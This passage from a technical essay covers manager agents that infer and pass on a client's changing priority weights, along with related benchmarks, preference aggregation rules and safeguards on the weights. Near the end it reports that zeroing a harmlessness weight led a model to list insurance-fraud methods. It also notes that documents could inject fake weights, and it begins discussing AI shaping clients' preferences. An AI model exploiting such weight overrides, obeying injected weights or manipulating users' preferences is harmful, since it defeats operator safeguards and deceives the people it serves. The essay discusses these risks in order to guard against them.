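The first shift is easy to spot within that time. A client picks C over A 8% of the time with the early weights and 90% of the time with the middle weights, so a single choice is strong evidence. The second shift is harder to spot because the client picks C over B 43% of the time with the middle weights and 86% of the time with the late weights. A manager that starts out sure of the middle weights and allows a 5% chance of change needs four choices of C in a row before the late weights become more likely than not.

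It can switch from B to C sooner than that. Switching too early loses only 0.03 per step, while switching correctly gains 0.185, so C is better on average once the probability of the late weights exceeds 0.14. This happens after two choices. A detector with a fixed threshold of 50% or 95% would switch later than it should.

Starting with a good compromise also makes it less harmful to notice a change late. A manager that starts with B and only ever switches to C can't do worse than always choosing B, however late it notices the last shift, as long as it doesn't switch before step 70.

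### Preferences that appear during the work

*ACCORD* (2026), a benchmark published in August, tests whether language-model agents can handle preferences that users reveal, form or relax during a task. It has 100 online-shopping and 100 travel-booking scenarios, in which a language model plays the user. The table gives an example of each kind of preference and the range of average scores across five models and two prompts, where 1 means fully satisfied. The averages cover only tasks that the agents completed.

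| Kind of preference | Example | Shopping | Travel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm but unstated | a shoe size the user didn't mention | 0.71–0.84 | 0.36–0.88 |
| Flexible and unstated | an ingredient rule the user could relax | 0.87–0.93 | 0.49–0.95 |
| Impossible | strawberry flavour, with vanilla as a fallback | 0.61–0.82 | 0.21–0.61 |
| Triggered | a shoe feature the user wants after hearing of it | 0.09–0.30 | 0.20–0.66 |

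The flexible preferences look easiest partly because a model still earns some credit when it misses one. No model satisfied every preference in as many as 30% of cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came closest, with 29.1% in shopping, and its best result in travel was 21%.

Direct questions can't bring out a triggered preference, because the user doesn't have it until the agent mentions the feature, so the agent has to show the user varied options. The very low shopping scores are based on only about 35 triggered preferences, though, and GPT-5.1, which played the users, revealed a triggered preference in only 78% of the cases where it should have. The paper describes triggered preferences as the hardest kind in both domains, but in travel Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored lower on impossible preferences.

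The second prompt required the agent to say before every step whether it was unsure about a preference and, if it was, to ask the user. This did not reliably help. GPT-5.1's score on triggered preferences in shopping rose from 0.18 to 0.30, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's stayed at about 0.22. Llama-3.1-70B asked so many questions that it completed only 22.5% of its travel tasks, down from 95.7%.

Stronger models have since replaced GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which both date from 2025. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026, revised in November) provides newer results. Each simulated user has six months of conversations, during which some preferences change after a life event. The user mentions the event but doesn't state the new preference. For example, a user who likes Socratic discussion becomes a chief executive and then wants direct advice. The model must pick the most suitable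 of five replies, one of which fits the outdated preference.

On 200 questions about changed preferences, GPT-6 Astra scored 28.5% and Gemini 4 Argon 63.5%. Giving them only the relevant conversations didn't help. Their scores on these shortened histories rose by 22 and 11 percentage points, respectively, when the user stated the change in one added sentence. Part of the difficulty was therefore inferring the change from a conversation about an event. People made a similar inference more often. Given the old preference and the conversation about the event, a majority of three annotators picked the intended new value in 87% of 60 cases.

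The results for the 25 older models are weaker evidence of a failure to update. Those models were on average only 2.7 points less accurate on changed preferences than on unchanged ones, so most of their errors had other causes.

### Telling a change of priority from other surprises

A choice the manager didn't expect can have several causes. The users in the ACCORD scenarios reveal something new or settle for less, but none of them reverses a priority, and a manager that changed its weights in response would often make matters worse.

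| What happened | Typical signal | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| The client's priorities changed | the client reverses an earlier choice between the same plans, on similar work | move the weights and discount older choices |
| A new preference appeared | the client objects to something that earlier choices never involved | add an objective and keep the old choices |
| A constraint proved impossible | the client accepts a fallback, but would still take the original | remove the option and keep the weights |
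| The task changed | the surprise occurs on one kind of work only | keep a separate estimate for that work |

Suppose plan C becomes unavailable because the reviewers are on leave, and a client with the late weights settles for B. If the manager records this as a choice of B over C, it will conclude that compliance matters less than before. But the client could only choose between A and B. Given those two options, a client with the late weights picks B 90% of the time and one with the early weights picks it 44% of the time, so the choice is evidence that compliance still matters. The manager can avoid the error by recording which options the client had.

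A change of task can look like a change of priority because people want different things from different work. A client may want a quick internal memo and a careful regulatory filing in the same week without having changed priorities. *EXACT* (2026) describes such differences between topics as contextual preference shifts. Its method stores preferences as explicit attributes and retrieves the ones that suit the current prompt.

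Outside events, such as a new regulation or a new boss, are useful clues that preferences have changed, but not proof. For their benchmark, Li and colleagues surveyed 160 people over 13 weeks about experiences they had planned and six preferences that each experience might affect. Only 17.5% of the events were followed by large changes in at least two of the six. In the running example, raising the allowance from 5% to 17.5% after such an event would raise the probability of the early weights to 0.93 after one choice of A, instead of 0.78. Without a surprising choice, the event would leave that probability at 0.18. A client's priorities may change at a different rate from personal preferences, but the manager can use events in this way whatever the exact figure.

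### When a question is worth its cost

The manager can also ask the user directly. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule for when to ask. The value of a question is the expected result of acting after the answer, minus the expected result of acting now. The agent asks only if that value exceeds the burden on the user.

Suppose the manager can ask whether speed comes first again, and the client answers truthfully. With the early weights at 0.78, the manager would use B without asking and expect 0.654 per step. With the answer, it would use A or C, depending on what the client said, and expect 0.714, a gain of 0.06 per step. At 0.36 the gain is 0.086, and at 0.01 it is only 0.002. If a question subtracts one point, roughly what the client gets from a step and a third of good work, asking is worthwhile at 0.78 when at least 17 steps remain and at 0.36 when at least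 12 remain. At 0.01 it is never worthwhile in a 100-step project.

Many agents use a simpler rule and ask questions until their confidence passes a threshold, regardless of how serious a mistake would be. Dong and colleagues compared this rule with their own on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choices and shopping, using simulated users. Their rule matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

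The calculation above overstates the value of asking, because the client's next reaction may answer the question anyway. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, account for this by comparing asking a question with acting now and being corrected later. When corrections were easy, their agent often found that asking added nothing. In household planning, where it could not count on corrections, it satisfied 56–59% of simulated users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask questions, and asked about a fifth as many questions. A manager should therefore be more willing to ask before it files something with a regulator than before it sends the client a draft.

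It also matters when an agent learns its goal. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) withheld part of an agent's instructions and supplied it at different points in the work. On short tool-using tasks with an unclear goal, agents succeeded at least once in three attempts 78% of the time if they learned the goal 10% of the way through, 50% if they learned it at 30%, and 39% at 70%, which was no better than never learning it. The paper concludes that asking after the midpoint is worse than not asking at all, but its coding results contradict this, since agents that learned the goal 90% of the way through still had a 71% success rate, compared with 46% for those that never learned it.

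These agents lacked information from the start, whereas a client who changes priorities makes previously correct information out of date. The same reasoning suggests asking soon after the first sign of a change, while most of the affected work is still ahead. Models don't reliably do this by default. When Gulati and colleagues let three models ask questions freely, GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. The first question came, on average, 43–50% of the way through.

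Some clients also mind being asked more than others. *PrefIx* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats how often an agent asks for confirmation as a separate preference that the agent has to infer from the user's behaviour. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) adds that when several tasks share one person, a question about one uses up attention that the others may need. The agent can keep working while it waits for the reply. In the example, plan B is a sensible choice for that time, because it loses 0.025 per step if the client has gone back to prioritising speed and 0.185 if not.

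## Letting a manager set the weights while workers do the tasks

A project with several workers needs someone to turn the client's reactions into instructions for each of them. Masters and colleagues suggested a two-level design in which a manager does this by estimating the client's weights and giving each worker a task with a single score to maximise.

Suppose the client in the example project writes at step 35 that the drafts are too rushed. The manager changes its weights from (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) to (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) and passes the new weights to the workers. A weight-conditioned worker takes the numbers as input, while an ordinary language model needs them in words. In *ARCANE*, Masters and colleagues put the weights in a rubric and pair each criterion with a verifier that scores the output from 0 to 1. The verifier can be a program that counts citations, for example, or a language model that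 judges tone.

This arrangement leaves a readable record, so if a worker delivers plan A at step 40, an operator can check whether the manager was still sending the early weights or the worker ignored the new ones. Masters and colleagues suggest that such records could also protect human workers from being blamed for failures they had little control over. One worker can also serve two clients with different priorities on the same day, and an operator can replace a worker without relearning the client's weights.

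However, the manager's translation may be unreliable. In *The End of Reward Engineering*, Su, Sun and Yu (2026) argue that language models should replace hand-written rewards for teams of agents, but they accept that two models may turn the same instruction into very different rewards. They also estimate that a call to GPT-4 takes 1–10 seconds, which is too slow to reset a robot's weights at every movement but fast enough for a client who responds every few steps.

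### When every worker follows the weights and the project is late

Dividing the work this way assumes that priorities for the whole project also make sense for each task. Deadlines show how this can fail.

Suppose a report is due in 11 days and requires collecting data, analysing it and writing it up, in that order. Each of three workers can do its task quickly, in 3 days, or carefully, in 4. The quick version scores 0.9 for speed and 0.5 for quality, the careful one scores 0.7 and 0.8, and both score 0.5 for compliance. Under the middle weights, the quick version totals 0.58 and the careful one 0.72. All three workers therefore correctly choose the careful version, but the report takes 12 days and is a day late.

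Raising the weight on speed for everyone doesn't solve this, because the workers all stay careful until speed has 1.5 times the weight of quality, and beyond that they all hurry. The report then takes 9 days and its average quality falls from 0.8 to 0.5. Having only one worker hurry works best, and meets the deadline with an average quality of 0.7. The manager can do this by sending the early weights to one worker and the middle weights to the other two. It should rush the task that loses the least quality, and not one that runs in parallel and has time to spare.

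The weights a manager sends to a worker can therefore differ from the client's. A good log would record both sets, since a reader who saw only the manager's might conclude that the client had asked for speed.

The manager also needs to know how much each task matters. *ARCANE* counts a rubric as aligned if it ranks the possible outputs in the same order as the client would. That is enough to pick the best output for one task, but not to divide a limited resource between two tasks. Suppose a review would be worth 0.4 to the client on the first task and 0.1 on the second, while the rubrics predict gains of 0.1 and 0.3. Both rubrics correctly rank the reviewed version higher, but a manager with only one reviewer would assign them to the second task, where the client gains less.

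### How managers did in Manager Agent Gym

Masters and colleagues tested three managers built on GPT-5 in 20 simulated workflows, with five random seeds for each. One worked step by step, reasoning about the project before every action. Another assigned every task at the start to the worker who seemed most suitable and then did not intervene. The third chose types of action at random, and GPT-5 filled in the details. Each manager could take at most 100 actions.

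| Manager | Goal completion | Constraint adherence |
|---|---|---|
| Step by step | 0.313 | **0.589** |
| Everything assigned at the start | **0.502** | 0.475 |
| Random actions | 0.135 | 0.432 |

Assigning everything at the start completed more of the goals and was faster in 16 of the 20 workflows. The step-by-step manager took 46.9 simulated hours on average, largely because tasks had to wait for human workers to finish earlier ones. This manager followed the constraints better, especially in work with many documents and audits. The results varied widely, with standard deviations in goal completion of about 0.2 for the two better managers.

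These scores do not show how well a manager responds to a preference shift. They are averages over whole runs, without separate figures for before and after a shift. The manager with the best goal completion made all its decisions before any shift, so it can't have succeeded by adapting. Goal completion also gives each deliverable a fixed number of points, whatever the client currently wants, so a manager can ignore a shift without lowering its score.

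The experiment did not test explicit reweighting either, because none of the simulator's 16 actions lets a manager set a worker's weights. The nearest equivalents are rewriting a task's instructions and sending a message. The step-by-step GPT-5 manager sent the client and workers a total of 213 messages in 100 runs. A version built on GPT-4.1 sent 509, but the two scored about the same on preference alignment, the measure that uses the client's weights. GPT-5's advantage was in planning. It split tasks into smaller ones 217 times, compared with 15 for GPT-4.1, and completed more of the goals.

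Models have improved a great deal since then, but a later benchmark leaves the same question open. *ClawArena-Team* (2026) compares twelve manager models that direct the same pool of workers, so differences in score come from the managers. Its 41 scenarios contain 258 rounds of work, but only 44 directly follow an update, so an average over all the rounds would mostly reflect the other 83%. The updates also do not necessarily change the priorities.

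### Changing the weights while a team is learning

A manager that changes the weights can do serious damage if its workers are still in training. In July 2026, Keddouri, Houhou and colleagues studied this with teams of three simulated agents (*Regime-Conditional Stabilisation of LLM-Augmented Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*). The manager, a small language model, turned an operator's instruction, such as to avoid collisions, into five weights between 0 and 5. When the agents had to cover a set of landmarks, the weights applied to each agent's closeness to a landmark, the team's overall coverage, collision avoidance, spacing and speed.

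The weights determined a bonus on top of the ordinary team reward. Each state has a potential,

Φ = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w₅φ₅,

where the φs are the state's scores on the five features. A step from one state to the next earns a bonus of γΦ(next) − Φ(current), so agents get credit for progress before they finish the task. Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that a bonus of this form leaves the best policy unchanged as long as the potential stays fixed. The bonuses along any route cancel out, except for a term that depends on where the agents started.

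The agents learned from a replay buffer, which stored the last 5,000 episodes with their rewards already calculated. These rewards were not updated when the weights changed. If the weight on coverage fell from 5 to 1, the agents kept learning from old steps whose bonus for improving coverage was now five times too large.

Keddouri and colleagues compared four kinds of training. The first used no bonus. The second, chosen as an extreme case, took new weights from the language model before every episode. The third, a smoothed version, moved the weights only a fifth of the way towards the model's latest answer each time. The fourth kept the weights fixed within long phases of training. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over five seeds.

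| Task | No bonus | New weights every episode | Smoothed weights | Weights fixed in phases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Spread: cover three landmarks | 74.4 | 15.2 | **86.7** | 84.1 |
| Level-Based Foraging: lift food together | 0.1 | 95.0 | **95.9** | 94.4 |
| SMAC 3m: win a three-against-three battle | 98.8 | 96.4 | **99.9** | 99.8 |

The constant changes were disastrous only in Simple Spread. In the foraging task, the agents almost never collected food without a bonus, so even an unstable one helped a lot. In the battle, they won nearly every time without a bonus, and the changes mainly made the results less consistent. Keddouri and colleagues propose that the danger of these changes depends on how well a team does without the bonus. They present this as a hypothesis because they had only one task of each kind.

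Outdated scores probably don't explain the whole collapse. When the researchers replaced their learning algorithm, QMIX, with VDN, a simpler one that uses the same kind of replay buffer, success in Simple Spread fell only from 80.0% to 75.2%, well within the variation between runs. Smoothing also does little to remove outdated scores. After a lasting change of instruction, the smoothed weights move about 90% of the way to their new values in ten episodes, while old scores can stay in the buffer for 5,000 episodes. Smoothing is better at damping rapid fluctuations, such as when a language model gives slightly different weights each time it reads the same instruction.

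### Why a finished policy is different

This harm comes from changing the weights during learning, when the policy can learn from outdated scores. A finished weight-conditioned policy is no longer learning, and its training covered many weight vectors, so changing its input weights at step 35 cannot cause this kind of collapse.

The agents in the July study had no such input. When Keddouri and colleagues froze a trained team and gave it ten different instructions, it succeeded 85% of the time and had a collision rate of 22% under every one. The instructions changed the calculated bonus, but the agents could not respond because they never received the weights. The researchers then resumed training for 5,000 episodes under each of three new instructions, with the weights held constant. Success fell from 80% to between 0% and 0.5%. They do not report a run that continued under the old weights,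 so restarting training may itself have caused some of the drop.

They conclude that human override is safer than retraining. A weight-conditioned policy is another way to follow new instructions, but it would need a different reward, because a client's priorities have to change what counts as success and the bonus only helps a team learn its task. Under Ng's theorem, the bonus is not supposed to change which policy is best, so even perfect training under the instruction to avoid collisions would not make the team give more priority to avoiding them.

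Even during training, a team can avoid outdated scores if its buffer stores each objective's score instead of the total, as the Minecart agents' buffer did.

### A robot that adjusts its own weights

*Transporting Unsecured Stacked Payloads with a Quadrupedal Robot via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Namura, Hiromoto and colleagues, 2026) adds an upper level to an already trained policy. The four-legged robot carries two loose, stacked boxes on a flat board. Moving quickly can throw the boxes off, but protecting them too carefully can keep the robot from moving forward.

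They first trained a weight-conditioned policy with one group of rewards for moving and another for keeping the boxes in place. They then froze that policy and trained a second network, the weight adjuster, to choose the weights from the robot's motion and joint sensors. The robot has no sensor for the boxes. The policy sends commands to the joints every 0.02 seconds, and the adjuster changes the weights at most every 0.08 seconds.

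Training also penalises the adjuster by λ times the squared change in the weights. If λ stays constant, shifting 0.4 of the weight in one jump incurs four times the penalty of shifting it in four equal steps. The coefficient λ is larger when the robot is stable and smaller when its posture or commands are changing quickly, so the adjuster can still react to a sudden slope.

On one steep slope, the weight given to the boxes was about 0.95 while the robot stood still, 0.5–0.7 when it set off on flat ground, 0.8 on the way up and 0.9 on the way down. Across eight real-world tasks with ten trials each, the robot succeeded 85.0% of the time, compared with 67.5% for a policy trained on one fixed combination of similar rewards. In simulation with two boxes, the difference was smaller, at 68.7% to 65.0%. The weight-conditioned policy had twice the training resources of the fixed one, so the adjuster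 may not account for all of the improvement.

The researchers also tested fixed weights, choosing the best setting for each terrain and load after seeing the results. These settings averaged 73.8%. The adjuster averaged 69.9%, or 94.7% of that figure, and spared the operator a search for good settings. However, the experiment does not show that changing the weights during a walk is better than choosing them well at the start.

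The policy trained with constant weights in each episode but still worked when the adjuster changed them partway through, which is the most encouraging detail for a manager agent. However, the adjuster always pursues the same overall goal, choosing whichever weights seem most useful on the current ground, much as the manager in the deadline example hurries one worker to finish the report on time. It doesn't read messages, so an operator who cared less about the boxes would have to bypass it and set the weights directly.

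### Setting the weights from the prompt

A language model's upper level can read the request itself. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Orchestrator*, trained a small network called an adapter to predict suitable weights from a prompt. Their training data consisted of prompts with the answers that people had preferred. Several reward models scored each preferred answer, and the target weight for objective k was proportional to

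e^(rₖ/τ),

where rₖ is the answer's score on that objective and τ controls how strongly the weights favour the highest score. If someone preferred plan B, with scores of (0.6, 0.85, 0.5), a τ of 0.2 would give target weights of about (0.20, 0.68, 0.12).

The method assumes that people wanted whatever the preferred answer was good at, which can be wrong. For example, if every plan also scored 0.95 for grammar, grammar would get the largest weight even though it could not have affected the choice.

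Liu and colleagues trained a 7B Qwen2.5 model with rewards for following instructions, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. On AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4o compares a model's answers with those of a reference model, the version with prompt-specific weights won 47.3% of the time, compared with 41.4% for a version trained with equal weights. On the harder Arena-Hard benchmark, the figures were 63.5% and 44.2%. The researchers also offer a proof that prompt-specific weights do better than fixed ones, but the theorem as stated gives only a lower limit on each method's loss, which can't show that the loss is small.

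In those comparisons, the adapter's weights were used in the training reward, so the results don't show how well a finished model can be reweighted. Another version of the method writes the weights into the prompt, where a client can override them. Clients may need to, because the adapter gives the same weights to any two clients who send the same prompt. Those weights can be a sensible starting point for a new task, but the manager still has to learn what each client wants.

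### Letting the objectives bid for control

*Auction-Based Online Policy Adaptation for Evolving Objectives* (Shabadi and Mallik, April 2026) replaces the manager with an auction. Each objective has its own policy. At regular intervals, every policy proposes an action and a bid, and the highest bidder controls the system for the next few steps. Policies would always bid the maximum if there were no penalty, so training subtracts one proportional to the bid. One version penalizes only the winner, and the other penalizes every bidder.

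A policy should bid high when its objective would suffer badly from losing control. Shabadi and Mallik call the difference between winning and losing its control gain. They prove that if everyone pays and there are at least three policies with a clear first and second, the one with the largest gain, G₁, wins with probability

1 − G₂/(2G₁),

where G₂ is the second-largest gain. A policy with twice as much at stake as its nearest rival wins 75% of the time, and one with only slightly more wins about half the time.

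In their main test, a robot on a grid must feed eight wandering cats before their requests expire. The score is the number of requests met minus the number that expired. The auction in which everyone pays scored 72.5, compared with 51.8 for the best single policy. When only the winner paid, the auction scored 49.4, so the payment rule matters a lot. In the Atari game Assault, both auctions beat a single policy even though most bids were zero and control was assigned almost at random. The researchers note that this gain may come from giving each objective its own policy rather than from the bidding.

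The auction adapts well when objectives are added or removed. To serve more cats, the operator adds copies of the same policy. The system went from 8 cats to 14 this way without retraining, but the least-served cat received an average of 4.1 meals per episode, down from 8.2. A different kind of objective, such as a new compliance rule, would need its own policy.

This approach is less suited to changing the weights on existing objectives. An operator could multiply each policy's bids by the client's weights. The researchers similarly boosted a battery-charging policy's bids by an amount that depended on the remaining charge, but they did not test changes in a client's priorities.

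An auction can also pass over good compromises. Suppose the manager had a plan that scored 0.82 on each of speed, quality and compliance. Its total would beat those of plans A, B and C in all three phases. But policies that each optimized only speed, quality or compliance would propose A, B and C respectively, so none would propose the best plan. Shabadi and Mallik describe a related weakness, in which one urgent request in a far corner draws the robot away from a larger group of cats.

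### How much is still unexplored

In October 2025, Masters and colleagues described this approach as unexplored with verifiable rewards and several agents. Other researchers have since tried most of its parts.

*ToolOrchestra* (2025) came a month later. It trains an orchestrator, a model that decides which tools and other models to call, using GRPO and a check on whether the task was solved. Each user has a preference vector with entries from 0 to 1 for particular tools, accuracy, computing cost and delay. A solved attempt earns the sum of its normalised measurements multiplied by these preferences. A failed attempt earns nothing, so users can't trade away correctness. Suppose two attempts both solve the task and score 0.3 and 0.8 on cost, where a higher score means a lower cost. A user who puts 1 on accuracy, 0.5 on cost and 0 on everything else gives them rewards of 1.15 and 1.40. The formula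 applies one preference vector to the whole attempt.

Other work trains only the manager. *E³-Orch* (2026) trains it with rewards for performance, cost and well-formed plans, while the agents that carry out the plans stay frozen. *EvoMAS* (2026) also trains a manager to assemble teams during a task, but in its main results the only reward comes at the end. The manager can change the workflow as the task develops, but the reward does not reflect changes in how the client wants to balance the objectives.

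*ARCANE* comes closest to the original proposal, but its manager sets the weights only before the work starts. The July study used an operator's instructions to change the weights for several agents and checked success automatically, but it changed the weights during training, and the finished agents could not respond to instructions.

The remark is therefore out of date for the individual parts, but it still holds for the complete system. None of these projects combines a client who changes priorities during a task, a manager that passes the new weights to several finished workers, and automatic checks on their output. The robot is the best evidence that the lower level can cope with such changes, but it has only two objectives and no co-workers. Splitting a client's weights among tasks that depend on each other, as in the late report, remains the least tested part.

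## Deciding who may change the weights and how far

A manager can pass new weights to its workers correctly but take those weights from the wrong person. Suppose four people have a stake in the example project. One runs sales and still prefers the early weights (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). The other three prefer the late weights (0.1, 0.3, 0.6). All four must share one report, so the manager needs a rule for combining their priorities.

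| Plan | Total for the sales lead | Total for each of the others | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | **0.69** | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.39 |
| B | 0.665 | 0.615 | 0.63 | **0.615** |
| C | 0.45 | **0.80** | **0.71** | 0.45 |

Averaging picks C, while protecting whoever is worst off picks B.

### Averaging, max-min and voting

Averaging counts everyone's gains and losses equally, and no other rule gives the group a higher sum. It's also easy to use because averaging the totals is the same as averaging the weights. The manager can give (0.225, 0.3, 0.475) to any weight-conditioned policy. But a majority's gains can outweigh a minority's losses. In a move from B to C, three people gain 0.185 each and the sales lead loses 0.215.

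The max-min rule instead maximises the lowest total. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) took this idea from egalitarian theories of social choice and applied it to language models in *MaxMin-RLHF*. Their method groups people by their past choices and fits a reward model to each group. It then repeatedly finds the group that the current policy serves worst and trains the policy for that group. They also proved that a policy trained on one pooled reward falls short of the best policy for a given group by at least an amount that grows as the group's preferences become more distinctive and its share of the data shrinks.

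In tests of the max-min approach, GPT-4 simulated users with two opposing sets of preferences. A single reward model predicted the second group's choices 70.4% of the time when the groups were equal in size, but only 42.0% when the first group was ten times larger. On another pair of groups, a policy trained on such lopsided data beat the original model 56% of the time by the majority's standards and 45% by the minority's. The max-min policy reached 58% and 56%, so protecting the minority did not measurably hurt the majority. However, the test had only 50 prompts, so the minority's gain was about five answers.

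MaxMin-RLHF fixes its compromise during training. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025) instead applies max-min while a frozen model writes. The model proposes several continuations, and a trained network predicts how each would eventually score on every objective. The decoder searches for the weights that make the proposals score worst, then keeps the proposal with the highest total under those weights. No one has to supply weights, but the method protects objectives rather than people. If all four stakeholders held the late weights, they would agree on C, but this decoder would still lean towards B because C scores only 0.2 on speed. An operator could protect people by replacing each objective's prediction with one stakeholder's weighted total.

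Max-min ignores how many people hold each set of weights. If 100 people held the late weights, it would still choose B, and they would lose a combined 18.5 points per step so that the sales lead could avoid losing 0.215. If the project consists of many separate tasks, the manager can do slightly better by using C for one task in eight and B for the rest, which gives everyone an average of 0.638. Another compromise is to pick the plan with the highest average among those that give everyone some minimum. A minimum of 0.4 allows C and a minimum of 0.5 forces B, so the group still has to agree on the minimum.

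One rule from bargaining theory is to multiply people's totals together. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, compare an answer worth 2 to everybody with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. The averages are equal, but the product is higher for the first answer. In the running example, the product is highest for C, by 0.23 to 0.15. The full bargaining version multiplies together people's gains over what they would each get if talks broke down. If that fallback is 0.43 for everyone, the sales lead gains only 0.02 from C, and the product is highest for B.

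Voting needs only rankings. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argue that developers should choose a voting rule deliberately instead of leaving the choice to the training method. One of their proposals needs no retraining. The model writes many candidate answers, simulated stakeholders rate them, and a voting rule picks the winner. Three of the four stakeholders here would vote for C. The choice of rule matters a lot in less lopsided cases. In the paper's example with 23 voters and three options, three well-known rules pick three different winners.

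Whoever writes the options can also affect the result. Borda count, which gives points by position in each ranking, puts C ahead of B by 6 to 4. If the manager adds three near-copies of B, each slightly worse than the last, B wins by 16 to 15. Language models often produce near-copies. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to large groups of similar answers, but somebody has to define when two answers count as similar.

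Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that this kind of trouble is unavoidable with rankings of three or more options. He considered rules that work for any set of rankings, respect unanimous preferences, and order two options using only how people rank those two. The only such rules that always produce a consistent group ranking make one person a dictator. A manager that has numerical totals can avoid this problem because averaging them meets all the conditions, but this assumes that 0.1 means as much to one person as to another.

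### Scaling and exaggeration

That assumption can decide the outcome. Suppose the sales lead persuades the manager that the project matters three times as much to sales, and the manager triples the sales lead's totals. Averaging now picks B instead of C, by 0.96 to 0.94. Max-min now picks C instead of B, by 0.80 to 0.615, because the sales lead appears to be well off. Tripling doesn't change which option wins a vote or has the highest product of totals, although the option with the highest product does depend on where each person's zero lies.

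Requiring everyone's weights to sum to one prevents this. It's a sensible convention for colleagues with similar stakes, but it doesn't establish that they care equally. If one person would lose their job over a compliance failure, the group may want to openly give that person more influence. Conitzer and colleagues note that the democratic norm of treating all voters alike may not always suit AI development, where some evaluators have more relevant experience.

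Comparisons alone give little information about how strongly people feel. Halpern and colleagues report bounds for the case where each person's scores run from 0 to 1 and each makes one comparison. The bounds depend on η, which measures how sharply choices follow scores. When η is large, every rule can, in the worst case, leave the group with an average score about η/2 times lower than the best available. Standard reward learning can do at least twice as badly. One method reaches the η/2 limit by choosing a lottery over answers that no other lottery beats on average in head-to-head votes. Asking each person for two comparisons can, under some conditions, remove the problem. A manager that estimates each stakeholder's weights separately is therefore in a better position than one that pools their choices.

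People may also exaggerate. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, one evaluator thinks an answer deserves 3 out of 10 and expects two others to give it 6. Reporting 0 instead of 3 lowers the average from 5 to 4. The median is 6 either way, so the evaluator would gain nothing by exaggerating if the median were used.

Requiring weights to sum to one limits exaggeration but doesn't prevent it. If only two people opposed the sales lead, averaging everyone's honest weights would still pick C, by 0.68 to 0.63. But the sales lead could make B win, by 0.61 to 0.60, by claiming to care only about speed. Under max-min, people can gain by pretending to be badly off. When the manager mixes B and C to raise the lowest total, one of the three compliance-minded stakeholders can claim to care only about compliance. B then seems to give that person just 0.5, and the share of tasks done with C rises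 from 12.5% to 27%.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) proves that people can manipulate both MaxMin-RLHF and a method that maximises average welfare. Under the second method, one dishonest participant can make the result almost arbitrarily bad by overstating a preference about a feature that nobody actually cares about. However, any method that never rewards lying can, in the worst case, achieve only 1/k of the best possible average welfare for k people.

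But worst cases are rare. One rule under which nobody gains by lying is to pick a stakeholder at random and use that person's weights. In the example, this rule averages 0.65, which is 91% of what C achieves, although the sales lead would get plan A a quarter of the time.

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose taking the median of people's estimated reward parameters, with a cautious allowance for errors in the estimates. The incentive to lie shrinks as each person supplies more data, and the policy approaches the best average as both people and data increase. But their proof assumes that a policy can set each feature independently, which fails whenever objectives conflict. In the example, no plan scores 0.9 on both speed and compliance. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (2024) shows that groups usually gain by misreporting when influence is free, so it relies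 on payments. Four colleagues could probably do as well by showing each other the weights they submit.

### Limits on the weights

Some weights should be off limits even if everyone agrees on them. With MAESTRO, the method from Lee and colleagues, anyone who can write the opening line of the prompt can set the weight on harmlessness to zero. At that setting, a PARM-guided model listed methods of insurance fraud. If a worker reads outside documents, one of them could also contain a line that looks like new weights. The operator should therefore set the weights through a channel that documents and ordinary users can't reach.

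The most direct protection is to keep safety out of the adjustable weights, as ProSocialAlign does. Banerjee and colleagues argue that weighted sums cannot give safety strict priority. Their method reduces harm in a separate step, which does not guarantee safety either, but users have no setting that turns it off.

A fixed floor, such as the compliance minimum of 0.5 that rules out plan A, applies whatever the weights. Floors suit legal duties and serious harms but work poorly for matters of degree, since a plan scoring 0.49 fails however good it is otherwise. They can also be slow to change. *Controllable Safety Alignment* (2024), which proposes adapting safety requirements at inference time, points out that developers must retrain a model to change principles they have trained into it. An external check avoids retraining, but the authority to edit it should then be narrower than the authority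 to edit the weights.

Permitted ranges by role are more flexible. The sales lead might be allowed to raise the weight on speed to at most 0.4, while only the compliance officer could lower the weight on compliance. The operator can work out in advance what a range allows. With speed capped at 0.4, plan B scores at least as high as plan A at every corner of the permitted region. Totals are linear in the weights, so the same holds everywhere inside the region, and plan A can't win. However, the cap also forbids the client's original early weights, so that client loses 0.025 per step in the first phase. The guarantee depends on the plans' scores, because a range limits only how much an objective counts and doesn't set a minimum score for it.

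Requiring approval for large changes keeps every setting available but involves a second person. Both of the client's changes in the example shift 0.4 of the weight, so both would need approval under a threshold of 0.25. If each approval took five steps, the delays would lose 2.2 points, about a third of the advantage of perfect adaptation over always choosing B. The system should measure each change from the last approved weights, or a user could avoid the threshold by making several small changes. The size of a change is an imperfect guide to its effect, because shifting 0.05 of the weight is enough to switch between A and B. It would be better to require approval when the predicted scores change a lot, for instance when a new setting would lower compliance by 0.2.

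For most projects, the sensible arrangement is a few floors, ranges wide enough for ordinary changes of mind, and approval for anything outside them.

### When the manager can change the client's mind

So far the stakeholders' priorities have come from outside the system. But a manager also writes reports, chooses which problems to mention and recommends plans, all of which can change what a client wants.

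Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, built a formal model of this. It adds one variable, θ, to the usual states and actions. θ stands for everything that affects how a person judges events, and in the running example it would be the client's weights. An action a can change both the situation s and the person, with probability

P(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a),

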